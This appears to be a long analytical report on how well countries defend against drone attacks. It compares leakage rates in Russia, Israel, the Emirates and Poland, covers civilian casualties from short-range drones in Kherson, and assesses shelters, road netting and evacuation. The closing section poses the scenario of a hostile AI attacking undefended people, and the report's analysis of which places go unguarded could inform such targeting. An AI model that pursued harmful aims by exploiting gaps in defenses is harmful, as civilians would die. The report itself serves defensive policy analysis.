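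The one outside check comes from Ruslan Leviev, founder of the Conflict Intelligence Team, who says in *Are Ukraine drones really exposing gaps in Russia's defense?* (Zhabina, 2026) that Russia downed more than 90 percent of the drones over Moscow in a large attack on June 18. That fits the rule, but Moscow is the best-defended place in Russia, so a larger share of drones probably gets through in an ordinary province.

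Damage reports suggest a less effective defense than the shoot-down counts do. Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026) reports that Ukraine's strikes that month affected about 60 percent of Russia's oil refining capacity. That figure may overstate the damage, because Militarnyi is a Ukrainian outlet and a plant can count as affected even if it is running again within days. Still, a defense could stop nine drones in ten all month and fail to protect the industry the attacker most wanted to hit.

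### Moscow and the rest of Russia

Russia has concentrated its defenses around Moscow. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Attack on Moscow* (2026) cites independent analysts who counted about 130 air defense positions in and around the city, 43 of them towers that Russia built between May and September 2025. The analysts verified at least 89 Pantsirs, short-range systems that combine guns and missiles, within 50 kilometers of Moscow, or one for every 88 square kilometers.

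Distance helps Moscow as well. The city lies about 450 kilometers from Ukraine, a three-hour flight for a drone at 150 kilometers an hour. Mayor Sergey Sobyanin said that about 600 drones flew toward the capital on the night of November 15 to 16, and that defenders destroyed 191 on the approach and most of the others much further away. If that is right, crews along the route destroyed up to two-thirds of the drones before the city's own defenses had to fire. Sobyanin did not say how many reached the city.

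Some drones do reach Moscow. On May 17, Ukraine hit three targets in and around the city in an attack that involved just over 120 drones, according to one of its units. On June 16 and 18, drones knocked out both main processing units at the city's oil refinery, according to Meduza's *Why are Moscow's air defenses struggling to stop drone attacks?* (2026). So even a very dense defense can let some drones through, and a few are enough to stop a refinery for days.

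About 40 percent of the drones on the record night flew toward Moscow, if Withington's rule gives the right total. The attacker in the allocation models might have left the city alone. Meduza thinks Ukraine targets Moscow partly because it is hard to hit, since getting through the strongest defenses in Russia embarrasses the Kremlin. An attacker with no interest in embarrassing the Kremlin would have less reason to send drones there.

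Distance has protected places far from the capital much less. Ukrainian drones first hit the Omsk oil refinery, Russia's largest, in July, according to RFE/RL's *Ukrainian Drones Hit Omsk Oil Refinery For The First Time* (2026), and hit it again on October 8. Meduza's *Black smoke rises over Russia's largest oil refinery* (2026) places the refinery 2,500 kilometers from the border and reports that the July strike halted it for a time. A drone flying at 150 kilometers an hour would take almost 17 hours to get there. If defenders stopped half of the drones in every hour, about one in 100,000 would get through. The drones must therefore spend most of the flight over land where hardly anyone shoots at them.

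The main reason seems to be a lack of sensors. Russia has no drone detection network that covers all its border regions, let alone the interior, and its different sensors and weapons can't automatically share what they detect. An analyst quoted by the Kyiv Independent also judged Russia's long-range radar coverage to be inconsistent. A 17-hour flight gives 17 hours of warning only if someone detects the drone at the start and keeps track of it. Ukraine has far less land but gets more warning from each hour of flight because its microphones and radars track a drone from province to province.

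The attack on Omsk supports only limited conclusions because neither side has said how many drones set out. The regional governor mentioned only one that reached the industrial zone, so Russia may have stopped most of them.

Several sources agree on what Russia left lightly defended, though most have an interest in saying so. In March 2026, Andrei Gurulyov, a member of Russia's parliament, said that the military cannot cover everything and has to prioritize major cities, regional capitals and important infrastructure. His remarks are reported secondhand in *Russia Too Massive to Defend Against Ukrainian Drones, Top Official Admits*, published by UNITED24 Media, which belongs to the Ukrainian state. In June, President Zelensky said that Russia had moved nearly 90 launchers from other regions to Valdai, where President Putin has a residence, and had gathered hundreds more around Moscow. Novikov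 (2026) could not verify this in *Zelenskyy says Russia is shifting air defenses to protect Moscow*. The reported shift is consistent with using a defended asset list when air defenses are scarce.

More direct evidence came in October, when Ukraine hit three of the six largest data centers of Yandex, the Russian internet company, within five days. None of them was in the Moscow region. Video showed people or automatic turrets firing at the drones with small arms. Meduza's *Ukrainian drones are hitting Russia's biggest data centers* (2026) concludes that Russia cannot yet build a layered drone defense anywhere except Moscow. The strikes look like displacement, but three strikes cannot prove it, since Ukraine may have wanted to hit those buildings wherever they stood.

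Russian companies outside Moscow spent about 100 billion rubles (roughly $1 billion) on their own protection in 2024 and probably twice that in 2025, according to *In Russia, Private Companies Have Been Left to Pick Up the Tab* (Prokopenko, 2026). The Finance Ministry refused to let them deduct the expense from their taxes. Companies cannot buy military air defense systems, so much of the money goes on makeshift measures such as nets. Rustam Minnikhanov, who heads the region of Tatarstan, told its industrialists in 2024 that "no one will protect us but ourselves." A refinery can raise money for nets, but a nearby village probably can't.

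### Israel and a five-hour flight

On the night of April 13, 2024, Iran attacked Israel with drones, cruise missiles and about 120 ballistic missiles. Israel's military counted about 170 drones and said that none of them reached its territory. In the twelve-day war of June 2025, the military counted roughly 1,000 Iranian drones and reported that almost none hit anything. No other country has published results as good against attacks of that size.

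The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks* reconstructs the April night from interviews with American personnel who took part. Planners divided the approaches into three corridors and assigned four fighters to each. Eight of the jets carried eight missiles each and four carried six, so they had 88 missiles for more than 200 targets, which probably included cruise missiles. They used up their missiles within 20 minutes. Other jets waiting on alert then took over, and ground crews rearmed aircraft between sorties.

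That relay depended on a long flight. Drones that got past the first jets still had far to go, so the fighters could turn round, catch up and shoot again. If the flight had taken 50 minutes instead of five hours, the first 88 missiles might have been most of what the defenders had time to fire.

Allied aircraft were just as important that night. American and British jets engaged many of the drones well before they reached Israel, which left Israel freer to concentrate on ballistic missiles. The interviews are better evidence of how the defense worked than of how much each country contributed, because the people interviewed were American, and American and Israeli pilots did not share a radio frequency.

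The desert also helped. A Shahed flies about as fast as a car on a highway, so a pilot has to check that a slow object on the radar is not a car. That takes little time over empty ground with few roads, and debris from a successful shot is much less likely to land on anyone there.

Israel's small size made the last stage easier. The country covers about 22,000 square kilometers, about a ninth the size of one of the five defended regions that CSIS proposed for the United States. Defenders can share weapons across much of the country, and the attacker has only a small area to aim at. But small size would not have been enough by itself, as Israel's record against attacks launched from nearby shows. In October 2024, no siren sounded before a single drone that Hezbollah launched from Lebanon hit an army base near Binyamina and killed four soldiers.

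American bases in Iraq, Syria and Jordan had a similar problem. Between October 2023 and July 2024, militias attacked eight of them 170 times, mostly with drones, according to *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense* in the trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems. Troops stopped two of the first four drones and about 80 percent of later ones. Older radars usually picked up a drone at about 6 kilometers, which left less than a minute to engage it. In January 2024, defenders at Tower 22, a base in Jordan, detected a drone but mistook it for birds or clutter, and it killed three soldiers.

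These bases were far smaller than Israel and had some of the most expensive equipment in the world, yet about one drone in five got through. Some of the drones may have flown more than 160 kilometers, so the distance at which the defenders noticed them was a bigger problem than the launch distance. This suggests that, for a population, having a small area to protect does not make up for detecting drones late.

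### The Emirates, less than an hour from Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran responded by attacking its Gulf neighbors as well. The Emirati defense ministry published running totals, which news outlets repeated.

| Date in 2026 | Drones since February 28 | Fell inside the country | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | 541 detected | 35 | 6.5% |
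| March 10 | 1,475 detected | 90 | 6.1% |
| March 31 | 1,977 engaged | | |
| April 6 | 2,210 engaged | | |

The March figures come from the Emirati newspaper Aletihad (2026), which reported on the first two days and later gave totals for the first eleven. *Iran conflict 2026* (Barton, 2026) and Aletihad's *UAE air defences successfully intercept 12 ballistic missiles* (2026) give the later totals. By then the ministry was counting drones "engaged," so these totals don't show how many were brought down.

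A leakage of 6 percent is very good for a country so close to the launchers. Defenders who stopped half of the drones every hour would have let more than half through in 50 minutes. To let only 6 percent through in that time, they would have to stop about 97 percent every hour. The Emirates must have made up for the short distance by concentrating a great deal of defense in a short stretch of sea and coast, and most of its 11 million people live in a few cities along that coast.

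Of the 35 drones that got through by the end of the second day, 21 struck civilian targets. The attacks had killed three people by then and six by March 10, among them Pakistani, Nepali and Bangladeshi workers. *UAE intercepts 19 ballistic missiles and 26 drones on Thursday* gives the ministry's toll in early April as nine civilians, two members of the armed forces and a contractor. Missiles and falling debris may have caused some of these deaths. If drones caused all of the first six, one person died for every 15 drones that got through, a somewhat lower rate than the ceiling for Ukraine in October.

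The daily figures varied more than the totals. On March 10, the Emirates detected 35 drones, and nine of them (26 percent) got through. At the usual rate, about two would have, and chance alone would very rarely produce nine. Crews may have been saving interceptors, or Iran may have found a weak spot. The defense did worse against 35 drones than it had against hundreds, so saturation cannot explain this result unless all 35 went to the same place.

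Iran was also launching fewer drones by then. The Emirates detected about 270 a day in the first two days, about 100 a day over the next nine, and then engaged about 24 a day for the rest of March. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iranian Ballistic Missiles, Cruise Missiles, and Drones* (2026) attributes the decline to American and Israeli strikes on Iran's ability to attack. These strikes thus provided part of the Emirates' protection, and a country without allies willing to carry them out would have faced more drones for longer.

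Gulf governments do not publish their interceptor stocks, but production figures show why shortages were a worry. *Defeating the Drones* (Mitchell Institute, 2026), a paper from an American airpower think tank, puts output of the PAC-3, the most advanced Patriot interceptor, at about 600 a year, with a contract to raise it to about 2,000. The Emirates had engaged 519 ballistic missiles by April 6. Firing two PAC-3s at each would have used up 1,038, or about 21 months' output at the old rate. Other systems fired some of those shots, but every Patriot fired at a drone left one fewer for the missiles that cheaper weapons cannot stop.

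The Mitchell Institute also states that Iran used nearly 1,000 drones against all American and allied targets in the first six weeks, but the Emirates alone counted more than twice as many. The ministry had a reason to count generously, since a higher count made its defenses look busier, but it was also much closer to the event. If the lower figure were right, the share of drones that got through Emirati defenses could be well above 6 percent, because the ministry could more easily have inflated the number shot down than the number that fell.

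The Gulf's most heavily guarded sites were also vulnerable. On March 27, a combined missile and drone attack on Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia destroyed an American radar aircraft and injured more than ten people.

### Launches from inside the border

All the defenses described so far work better when defenders know roughly where drones will come from. Defenders lose that advantage when a drone is launched inside the country. Such a drone never crosses the perimeter, and its flight may last only minutes.

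On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with small drones that it had smuggled into Russia, destroying or damaging more than 20 bombers. One of the bases was in eastern Siberia, over 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. Long-range drones would have had to fly over Russian territory for more than a day to reach it, but the distance did not protect it from the smuggled drones. Twelve days later, at the start of its air war against Iran, Israel used drones that it had hidden there to attack radars and communications, which helped the aircraft arriving from outside.

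A better perimeter does little to reduce total leakage when many drones start inside it. Suppose a perimeter stops 90 percent of the drones that try to cross it, there is no other defense, and a fifth of the attacker's drones start inside. Then 8 percent of all the drones get through the perimeter and another 20 percent never have to cross it, so total leakage is 28 percent. Raising the perimeter's success rate from 90 to 99 percent, probably at great expense, lowers leakage only to about 21 percent.

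Defenses at the target do not have this weakness if they are switched on and someone is watching. Internal launches are therefore an argument for point defense, or for area defense in the strict sense. They are also an argument for police and customs work, because the best time to stop such an attack is before the drones take off.

The June attack has limits as a precedent. Samuel Bendett, an expert on Russian drones at the Center for a New American Security, says it took a year and a half to plan. It was a single strike on rare and valuable aircraft parked in the open. An attacker who wanted to kill people across a whole country, night after night, would need a steady supply of drones inside it, and every delivery would give the police another chance to notice.

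### Poland in peacetime

On the night of September 9 to 10, 2025, Russia launched about 800 drones at Ukraine, and some entered Poland. The Foreign Policy Research Institute counts 19 that entered, of which Dutch F-35 fighters shot down three. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that about 20 entered and four were shot down. On either count, at least four-fifths of the drones that entered Poland were not shot down.

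Distance cannot explain this. A drone from Russia has to cross Ukraine or Belarus to reach Poland's eastern border, so Poland could have had hours of warning. The attack was also far too small to saturate air defences, given that the Emirates stopped hundreds of drones a day. The Foreign Policy Research Institute points to the older type of radar on Poland's F-16s, which scans slowly and has trouble telling a low, slow drone from a vehicle. The F-16s were flying over roads and towns, unlike the fighters in 2024, which flew over desert.

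Rules on when to fire probably mattered as much. In peacetime, with airliners in the sky and people asleep below, a commander may reasonably let an apparently stray drone crash in a field rather than fire a missile over a village. The low rate therefore reflects what Poland and its allies were ready and willing to do that night. Nobody in Poland died, and the defenders might have done much better against an attack that was clearly killing people. But an attacker can choose to strike in peacetime, and most countries have defenses closer to Poland's in 2025 than to Israel's.

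### Putting the cases side by side

The areas and populations below are rounded, and the distances are approximate.

| Case | Area (km²) | Population | Distance from attacker | Drones | Reported leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, November 2026 | 17.1 million | 144 million | 450 km to Moscow, 2,500 km to Omsk | 15,800 claimed shot down | None; rule of thumb 10% |
| Israel, April 2024 | 22,000 | 10 million | 1,000 km | about 170 | 0% |
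| Israel, June 2025 | 22,000 | 10 million | 1,000 km | about 1,000 | under 1% |
| Emirates, February 28 – March 10, 2026 | 84,000 | 11 million | 150 km to Dubai | 1,475 | 6% |
| Poland, September 2025 | 313,000 | 37 million | several hundred km | 19 crossed the border | about 84% |

The order is roughly consistent with distance helping and size hurting, but the five rows differ in too many other ways to establish either. Israel had American and British pilots, and the Emirates had two air forces bombing the launchers. Both countries are also rich and had prepared for this enemy for years. Russia's defenses have been wearing down since 2022, while the April attack on Israel lasted one night. Ukraine's leakage rose tenfold between February and October 2025, so a defense's results can change greatly over a long campaign while the country's size and distance stay the same.

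The columns also measure slightly different things, and each defender did its own counting. Israel's military reported drones that entered its territory or hit something, the Emirates reported drones that fell on their territory, and Withington's rule refers to drones that hit their targets.

The hardest effects to separate are those of a country's size and the density of its defenses. Russia is enormous and, outside Moscow, thinly defended. Nobody has observed a vast country with defenses as dense as the Emirates', so the cases do not show whether such a country would do as well. The number of systems required may explain why none exists. At Moscow's density of one Pantsir for every 88 square kilometers, Russia would need about 194,000 to cover its territory. Israel would need about 250 and the Emirates about 950, which a rich state might just manage.

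## Short-range drones against civilians, and protection on the ground

Most of the drones described so far flew long distances toward refineries, power plants, bases and capitals, but along the Ukrainian front, operators watching live video have steered small drones at people on bicycles, in cars and in their own yards. This is the well-documented case closest to a drone attack on a population for its own sake. The Kherson region has suffered most. The Dnipro River separates the two armies there, and Russian positions lie a few kilometers from the city of Kherson.

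*What Can We Do About Drone Attacks on Civilians?* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a worldwide rise since early 2024 in the use of cheap short-range drones to kill civilians. The foreword to a Norwegian Refugee Council report, *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), draws on visits to Ukraine, Gaza, Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo, where drones can make it dangerous to go to market or wait for a bus. The records from Ukraine are unusually detailed because UN monitors were already working there when the invasion began.

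### How the UN counts casualties

The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (HRMMU), part of the UN human rights office (OHCHR), keeps a record for each person killed or injured. It includes a case only if the evidence gives "reasonable grounds to believe" that it happened as described. According to OHCHR's *Situation of human rights in Ukraine* (2026), this standard is met when a body of verified information would lead an ordinarily prudent observer to believe it. In the six months the report covers, Mission staff made 185 field visits and interviewed 1,830 people. They check testimony against other material, including photographs, forensic records, court documents and hospital data, according to a July 2022 OHCHR casualty update.

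Counting casualties takes time, so first counts are usually too low and the latest month tends to look a little safer than it was. The aid group HI reported 148 killed and 929 injured in October 2025. A year later, HRMMU's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — October 2026* (2026) put the toll for that same month at 183 killed and 1,021 injured, which is 24 percent more deaths and 10 percent more injuries. The count for May 2026 was 274 deaths in UN Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — May 2026* (2026) and had risen to 282 by July, according to UN News (2026).

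Lack of access is a bigger problem. Russia does not let the Mission into occupied territory, and people there are often afraid to talk by phone. In October 2026, Russian authorities reported at least 90 people killed in occupied areas, while HRMMU had verified 12 civilian deaths. Some of the other 78 may have been soldiers, or may not have died as reported, but the true civilian figure is probably well above 12. Heavy fighting also leads to undercounting on government-held ground. RFE/RL's *Civilian Death Toll In Ukraine At Least 8,500* (2023) quotes OHCHR's view that actual figures were "considerably higher," partly because reports from places such as Mariupol still lacked corroboration. The Mission also has a small staff. The head of its casualty unit told Airwars, which tracks civilian harm in war, in 2022 that the Mission had 37 human rights officers and that only a small unit worked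 on casualties full time.

### The toll from short-range drones

*Deadly Drones* (HRMMU, 2025) covers the period from the invasion in February 2022 to the end of April 2025. HRMMU verified that short-range drones killed 395 civilians and injured 2,635 in that time. They caused few casualties in 2022, but monthly casualties doubled in July 2024 and kept rising. HRMMU also identified where more than 100 Russian drone videos from the Kherson region were filmed.

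Attacks on government-held territory caused 89 percent of the casualties, a figure that UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025) repeats. The study attributes 62 percent of the casualties in government-held areas to the Kherson region, where drones killed 179 people and injured 1,481. Kherson's share of all 3,030 casualties is 55 percent, which may be too high because the Mission could not fully count casualties on the other side of the front.

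Nearly half of the casualties in government-held areas were people travelling or outdoors. Drones killed or injured 409 people in private cars, 159 on buses, and 721 on foot, bicycles or mopeds. Two-thirds of all victims were men, compared with 50 to 55 percent for other weapons in the Kherson region, which suggests that some operators assumed any man was a soldier.

The toll grew much worse in 2026. The table gives the Mission's first count for each month. The February and April figures come from UN Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — February 2026* (2026) and OHCHR's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — April 2026* (2026). The March and July figures come from UNITED24 Media's *Short-range drones emerge as deadliest weapon for civilians near frontlines, UN says* (2026) and Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026). The September figure comes from EconoTimes.

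| Month in 2026 | Killed | Injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 52 | 222 | 274 |
| March | 66 | 369 | 435 |
| April | 80 | 481 | 561 |
| May | 64 | 539 | 603 |
| July | 111 | 710 | 821 |
| September | | | 562 |
| October | 68 | 380 | 448 |

Civilian casualties from short-range drones set a new record each month from April to July 2026. HRMMU's *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports the June record. Short-range drones killed 418 people in the first half of the year, up from 218 in the same months of 2025, according to Dengi.ua's *Drone and Missile Attacks* (2026). They caused 27 percent of all civilian casualties in July and 19 percent in October, though long-range weapons still caused more.

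The fall in October was partly local to the Kherson region, where all weapons together killed six people and injured 105, compared with 34 killed and 424 injured in July. HRMMU thinks a temporary cease-fire around Oleshky, on the Russian-held side of the river, may explain some of the difference. During the cease-fire, HRMMU recorded no casualties from attacks anywhere in the region, although mines continued to kill or injure people. No air defense there has come close to that result, but the protection lasted only as long as both armies kept to the agreement.

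### Defending Kherson

Ukrainian forces in Kherson jam drones, shoot at them from the ground and patrol the roads. According to regional administration figures in Ukrinform's *Херсонщину за тиждень атакували понад 5,6 тисячі російських дронів*, Russia sent more than 5,600 drones in the first week of June 2026, and the defenders "suppressed" 93 percent of them. Russia sent about 7,900 in all of June 2025.

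A rate of 93 percent is better than Ukraine as a whole achieved against long-range drones in most months of 2026, yet Kherson is still among the most dangerous places in the country because so many drones are sent against it. If the defenders let through 7 percent of 5,600 drones in a week, about 390 got past them, or 56 a day. Even if they stopped 99 percent, eight a day would get through.

There are two reasons to doubt the 93 percent figure. First, operators control some of the drones through a thin fiber-optic cable, so jamming doesn't work on them. Ukrinform puts the share of fiber-optic drones at between 10 and 50 percent, depending on the part of the region. Where it is 10 percent, defenders who jammed every radio-controlled drone would still need to stop 30 percent of the fiber-optic drones to reach 93 percent overall. Where it is 50 percent, they would need to stop 86 percent of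 them, presumably by shooting, which is hard to believe. Second, the administration may be leaving undetected drones out of its count.

By late October, the governor cited up to 6,500 drone strikes a week on a region where 140,000 people remain (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia used everything but nuclear weapons against civilians in Ukraine’s Kherson Oblast*). He was probably counting drones sent rather than drones that hit, since the number is close to the June count and the casualties are far lower.

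All weapons together killed or injured 235 people in Kherson in May, or about 53 a week. Even if drones caused all of these casualties, that would be only one casualty for every seven drones that got through at June's rate, and one death for about every 120. The corresponding upper limit for Shaheds in October was one death for every nine that got through. Short-range drones carry small charges, and many are aimed at soldiers, equipment or buildings. They endanger civilians because so many are used, so often. In July, Kherson's casualties amounted to about one for every 300 people living in the region.

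Short-range drones are hard to stop largely because they take off so close to their targets. They can exceed 100 kilometers an hour, so one launched 5 kilometers away can arrive in about three minutes or less. A Shahed on its way to Kyiv passes many defending crews, while a drone crossing the Dnipro may pass only one, and the next drone can reach that crew too.

The strip is also getting wider. *Deadly Drones* reports that the reach of short-range drones beyond the front line grew from around 10 kilometers to around 30 within about a year. That expands the area in danger from about 1,000 to 3,000 square kilometers for every 100 kilometers of front. The Congressional Budget Office's set of 12 fixed jammers protects about 260 square kilometers in ideal conditions, so protecting each 100-kilometer stretch would now take about 140 jammers, up from about 46.

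### Life under the drones

Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025) describes drone attacks in two riverside districts of Kherson during 2024. It draws on interviews with 59 people and on videos that the researchers checked against satellite images. Drones attacked grocery stores and delivery vehicles, and by November most of the stores had closed or moved. People then had to travel further to buy food, which exposed them to more drones. By October, buses no longer went to much of the suburb of Antonivka. The city council counted 37 damaged water, gas and power sites that its workers could not repair because of the attacks.

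Many people responded by staying indoors. Those who went out listened for the buzz of a motor and looked for trees to hide under. In 2026, people who had left frontline towns told the Mission that they felt hunted while shopping, walking their dogs or working in the yard. HRMMU (2026) also found that short-range drones had obstructed evacuations and aid, and had left some communities more isolated.

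Drone attacks badly disrupted medical care. By April 2025, drones had attacked ambulances and rescue workers at least 29 times. A doctor in the Dnipropetrovsk region told OHCHR that crews could no longer follow emergency procedures for severe injuries because they could not reach the injured and evacuate them quickly. In a village in the Kharkiv region, the only family doctor left, then the mobile pharmacy stopped coming, and in October 2025 the nurse left too. The roughly 400 people who remained, most of them elderly, had no basic health care. At a hospital in the Mykolaiv region, patients over 70 were arriving so late that some needed amputations. Counts of drone casualties will leave out most of these people because no drone hit them.

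Antonivka's population fell from 4,570 in May 2024 to 2,300 in December. Of the roughly 4,000 residents who remained at the start of November, 1,700 left within two months. This suggests that many people who had already endured a lot reached their limit at about the same time.

### Warning and shelter

Passive protection starts with warning, which costs very little per person. Ukraine's acoustic sensors cost about $5 million for the whole country, and sending a phone or siren alert to one more household costs almost nothing. Warnings reach nearly everyone threatened by long-range weapons. OHCHR offers some indirect evidence that they save lives. In some raids in 2025, cruise missiles arrived just after the drone alert had ended, and casualties were higher because people had left their shelters.

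The same alert system helps much less against short-range drones. OHCHR reports that newer models enter cities without setting off an alert. Frontliner points out that people cannot learn from a nationwide alert whether the road to the next village is safe. A region-wide alert would be hardly more useful, because with 800 drones a day it would seldom end. Residents mostly rely on hearing the drones, which gives them seconds of warning.

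Shelter is the most expensive kind of passive protection, and three countries have built it on a national scale. Swiss law has long required shelter space for every resident. Finland requires a shelter in most large new buildings, and the owner pays for it. Israel has required a reinforced room in new homes since the early 1990s, but its State Comptroller reported in 2020 that about 2.6 million people lacked adequate protection near their homes. The figures below are approximate and come from the Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection, Finland's Interior Ministry and Israel's State Comptroller.

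| Country | Population | Shelter | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 9 million | 370,000 shelters, 9 million places | Nearly everyone |
| Finland | 5.6 million | 50,500 shelters, 4.8 million places | 86% |
| Israel (2020) | 9.2 million | Rooms in homes and shared shelters | 72% |

For years, Swiss builders who did not provide a shelter paid a fee of up to 800 francs, or roughly $1,000, for each missing place. Building a place probably costs more, but at $1,000 each, sheltering all 20 million people in Veldia would cost $20 billion. Putting one of the Congressional Budget Office's fullest sets of counter-drone equipment in every 100 square miles of Veldia would cost about $71 billion. If Veldia had four times as much land with the same population, the equipment would cost four times as much, but the cost of the shelters would not change. The equipment would also wear out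 within about five years, while concrete shelters last for decades.

Shelter costs depend on the number of people because a person takes up about the same amount of space in a village as in a city. By contrast, the earlier cost estimate for active defense was more than 100 times as high per resident in rural America as in its towns and cities. Shelters also cost more per person in rural areas, though the gap is smaller, because one large room under an apartment block costs less per person than a small one under each farmhouse. Finland's shelter law applies only to buildings above a certain size, so the 14 percent of Finns without a shelter place probably live mainly in areas of smaller houses.

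The three systems also suit different amounts of warning. Finns use many of their shelters for storage or sport and have up to 72 hours to clear them, which is soon enough before a war but too slow when a drone is already in the air. Israelis near a border may have less than a minute, so the shelter has to be inside the home. Of the three, the Israeli design comes closest to what people in Kherson need. An ordinary house gives some protection from a grenade-sized charge, although Human Rights Watch interviewed a couple who were injured by a drone at home.

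Shelters can also gather people in one place. On November 2, 2026, bombs struck a school and its underground shelter in Komyshuvakha, in southeastern Ukraine, where people had come to collect aid. Ukrainian authorities later put the death toll at 72, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine. A short-range drone carries far too little explosive to do the same, but no shelter program removes the need for supplies that brought people there.

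Schools have the same difficulty. By September 2025, Ukraine had 33 fully underground schools in five regions. Some communities, including the city of Kherson, could not open more because children would have had to risk drone attack on the way.

### Roads, nets and darkness

People have to go out for food, water, work and medicine, so the next kind of protection covers the roads they use. Ukraine has hung netting over roads near the front to catch drones. The cost of netting depends on the length of road covered. Suppose Veldia has to protect a strip 30 kilometers deep along one of its 500-kilometer sides, an area of 15,000 square kilometers, and people there depend on 500 kilometers of main road. Netting 10 meters wide over those roads would cover 5 square kilometers, or one three-thousandth of the strip.

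A perfect net over every road would have prevented roughly a fifth to a half of the casualties in government-held areas in the 2025 study. People in cars and on buses made up 21 percent of those casualties. People on foot, bicycles and mopeds made up another 27 percent, but some of them were in gardens and fields. Real nets have gaps, and the crews who repair them are exposed while they work.

It is harder to say whether nets have saved lives. Casualties kept rising through July 2026 while nets covered more of the front, but Russia was also sending about three times as many drones at Kherson as a year earlier. Comparing roads with and without nets would also be misleading, because authorities have good reason to cover the most dangerous roads first, and people drive more on roads they trust. A fair test would compare casualties per trip on the same roads before and after nets were installed,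 adjusted for the number of drones. The mechanism is plausible enough that it seems sensible to build nets without waiting for such a test.

Displacement can happen within a single journey. If nets cover 8 kilometers of a 10-kilometer trip, the exposed distance falls by 80 percent, but the danger falls by less if attacks shift to the uncovered 2 kilometers, which usually include the walk from the road to the front door.

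Some residents told HRMMU that they traveled at night or in fog, hoping that drones could not see them. Anyone with a car can do this for free, but there is little evidence that it works, and some short-range drones carry infrared cameras. It is also of limited use to people who need to reach a clinic or workplace that is open only by day.

One delivery truck can bring bread to 50 households that would otherwise each send someone out, but the truck is a more valuable target than any one shopper. An official in Antonivka told the Mission that drones had attacked every aid center there, even though organizers had varied where they stored and handed out supplies. Bread trucks stopped going to some villages. The worst attack in the 2025 study hit a company bus in Marhanets, killing ten people on their way to work and injuring 57. Spreading people out makes each attack less deadly but requires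 more trips, and the better choice probably varies by village.

### Leaving

Evacuation has the strongest evidence in its favor. Children made up less than 2 percent of the casualties in *Deadly Drones*, and HRMMU thinks mandatory evacuation of families is probably part of the reason. OHCHR's figures for June to November 2025 also fit this explanation. Children were about 2 percent of civilian casualties from short-range drones in government-held areas, compared with about 5 percent of those from all weapons across the country, including in distant cities. Parents also keep children indoors, and a few operators may hold their fire when they see a child, which could account for some of the gap.

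The city of Kostiantynivka, in the Donetsk region, shows both the benefit and the limit of leaving. It had 67,350 residents before 2022, and more than 90 percent had left by late 2025 as the front came within 10 kilometers. Weapons of all kinds still killed or injured at least 427 people there between June and November 2025, up from 238 in the same months of 2024. If about 6,700 people were living there, that is one casualty for every 16 residents. If the others had stayed and faced only half that risk, there would have been about 1,900 more casualties in those six months.

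Ukraine evacuated more than 133,000 people from frontline areas between June 1 and November 21, 2025. The state and aid groups bear part of the cost by providing transport and accommodation, and families bear the rest. One transit center with 100 beds received nearly 400 people in a day. Evacuees told OHCHR that they could not afford rent in safer areas and now had to buy food they used to grow. Some had gone back or were considering it.

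The people who stay are disproportionately old or disabled. People over 60 are a quarter of Ukraine's population, but they were 46 percent of the civilians killed near the front in the second half of 2025. Some have nowhere to go, and others will not leave their homes. One older woman left only after the post office closed and her medicine stopped arriving. Anyone who leaves must travel through the area the drones can reach, and waiting for a safer moment may make that trip longer.

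Evacuation also requires a safe destination. In Ukraine, a family that moves 100 kilometers from the front is out of range of short-range drones, although not of Shaheds. If short-range drones could take off anywhere in the country, moving away from the front would not put people out of range, and they would have to rely on protection where they already live.

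## Whether a hostile AI would gain by attacking undefended people

The argument against relying on point defense is that governments defend only a short list of places, and a hostile AI could pursue its aims without attacking any of them, so even excellent defenses there might save few lives. The short list is documented. Whether an AI could ignore it, and how many people would die if it did, depends on what the AI wants, how many drones it has and how many it uses per person killed.

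### Who guards a park

US authorities set up counter-drone sensors at major airports and events such as the Super Bowl, but not at schools, parks or outdoor malls, according to *The Drone Threat to America's Cities* (Stodder, 2026). Stodder, who oversaw counter-drone policy at the Department of Homeland Security under President Obama, recalls that the department tried for a time to leave the problem to other agencies because it had no good solution. More sensors alone would not solve it, because a city-wide network would mostly detect hobbyists and deliveries. The country has over 837,000 registered drones, and smaller ones don't need to be registered. During the 2024 Paris Olympics, French forces intercepted 90 drones and arrested 85 pilots, most of them tourists who didn't know the rules.

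American law has followed the same pattern. Bell (2022), in *Countering Swarms*, explains that the military could destroy a drone at home only if it threatened a "covered facility or asset," which is a defended asset list written into a statute. Congress did not let local authorities use jammers until late 2025. As of June 2026, they still needed training and certification under regulations that the Justice Department had not finished, and private infrastructure owners could not use jammers. A government under attack could suspend such rules in a day, but it could not buy sensors and train crews that fast.

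### The dispute over "Slaughterbots"

In November 2017, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, released an eight-minute film called "Slaughterbots." In it, palm-sized drones recognize people and kill them without a human operator. A fictional executive boasts that $25 million worth could kill half a city. If the city has a million people, that is $50 per victim, less than most hobby drones cost. The campaigners showed the film at a United Nations meeting on weapons in Geneva, and it had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018.

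Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, answered within weeks. CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), the opening of that answer on the website of Scharre's think tank, calls the film effective propaganda and a failure as an argument for a ban. Scharre agreed that the technology existed. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four assumptions that he thought ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful":

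- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defense against them exists.
- Governments cannot keep military weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre added that something as simple as chicken wire would stop the drones in the film. In an interview published by WKAR (2017), he said that a weapon with no countermeasure is science fiction.

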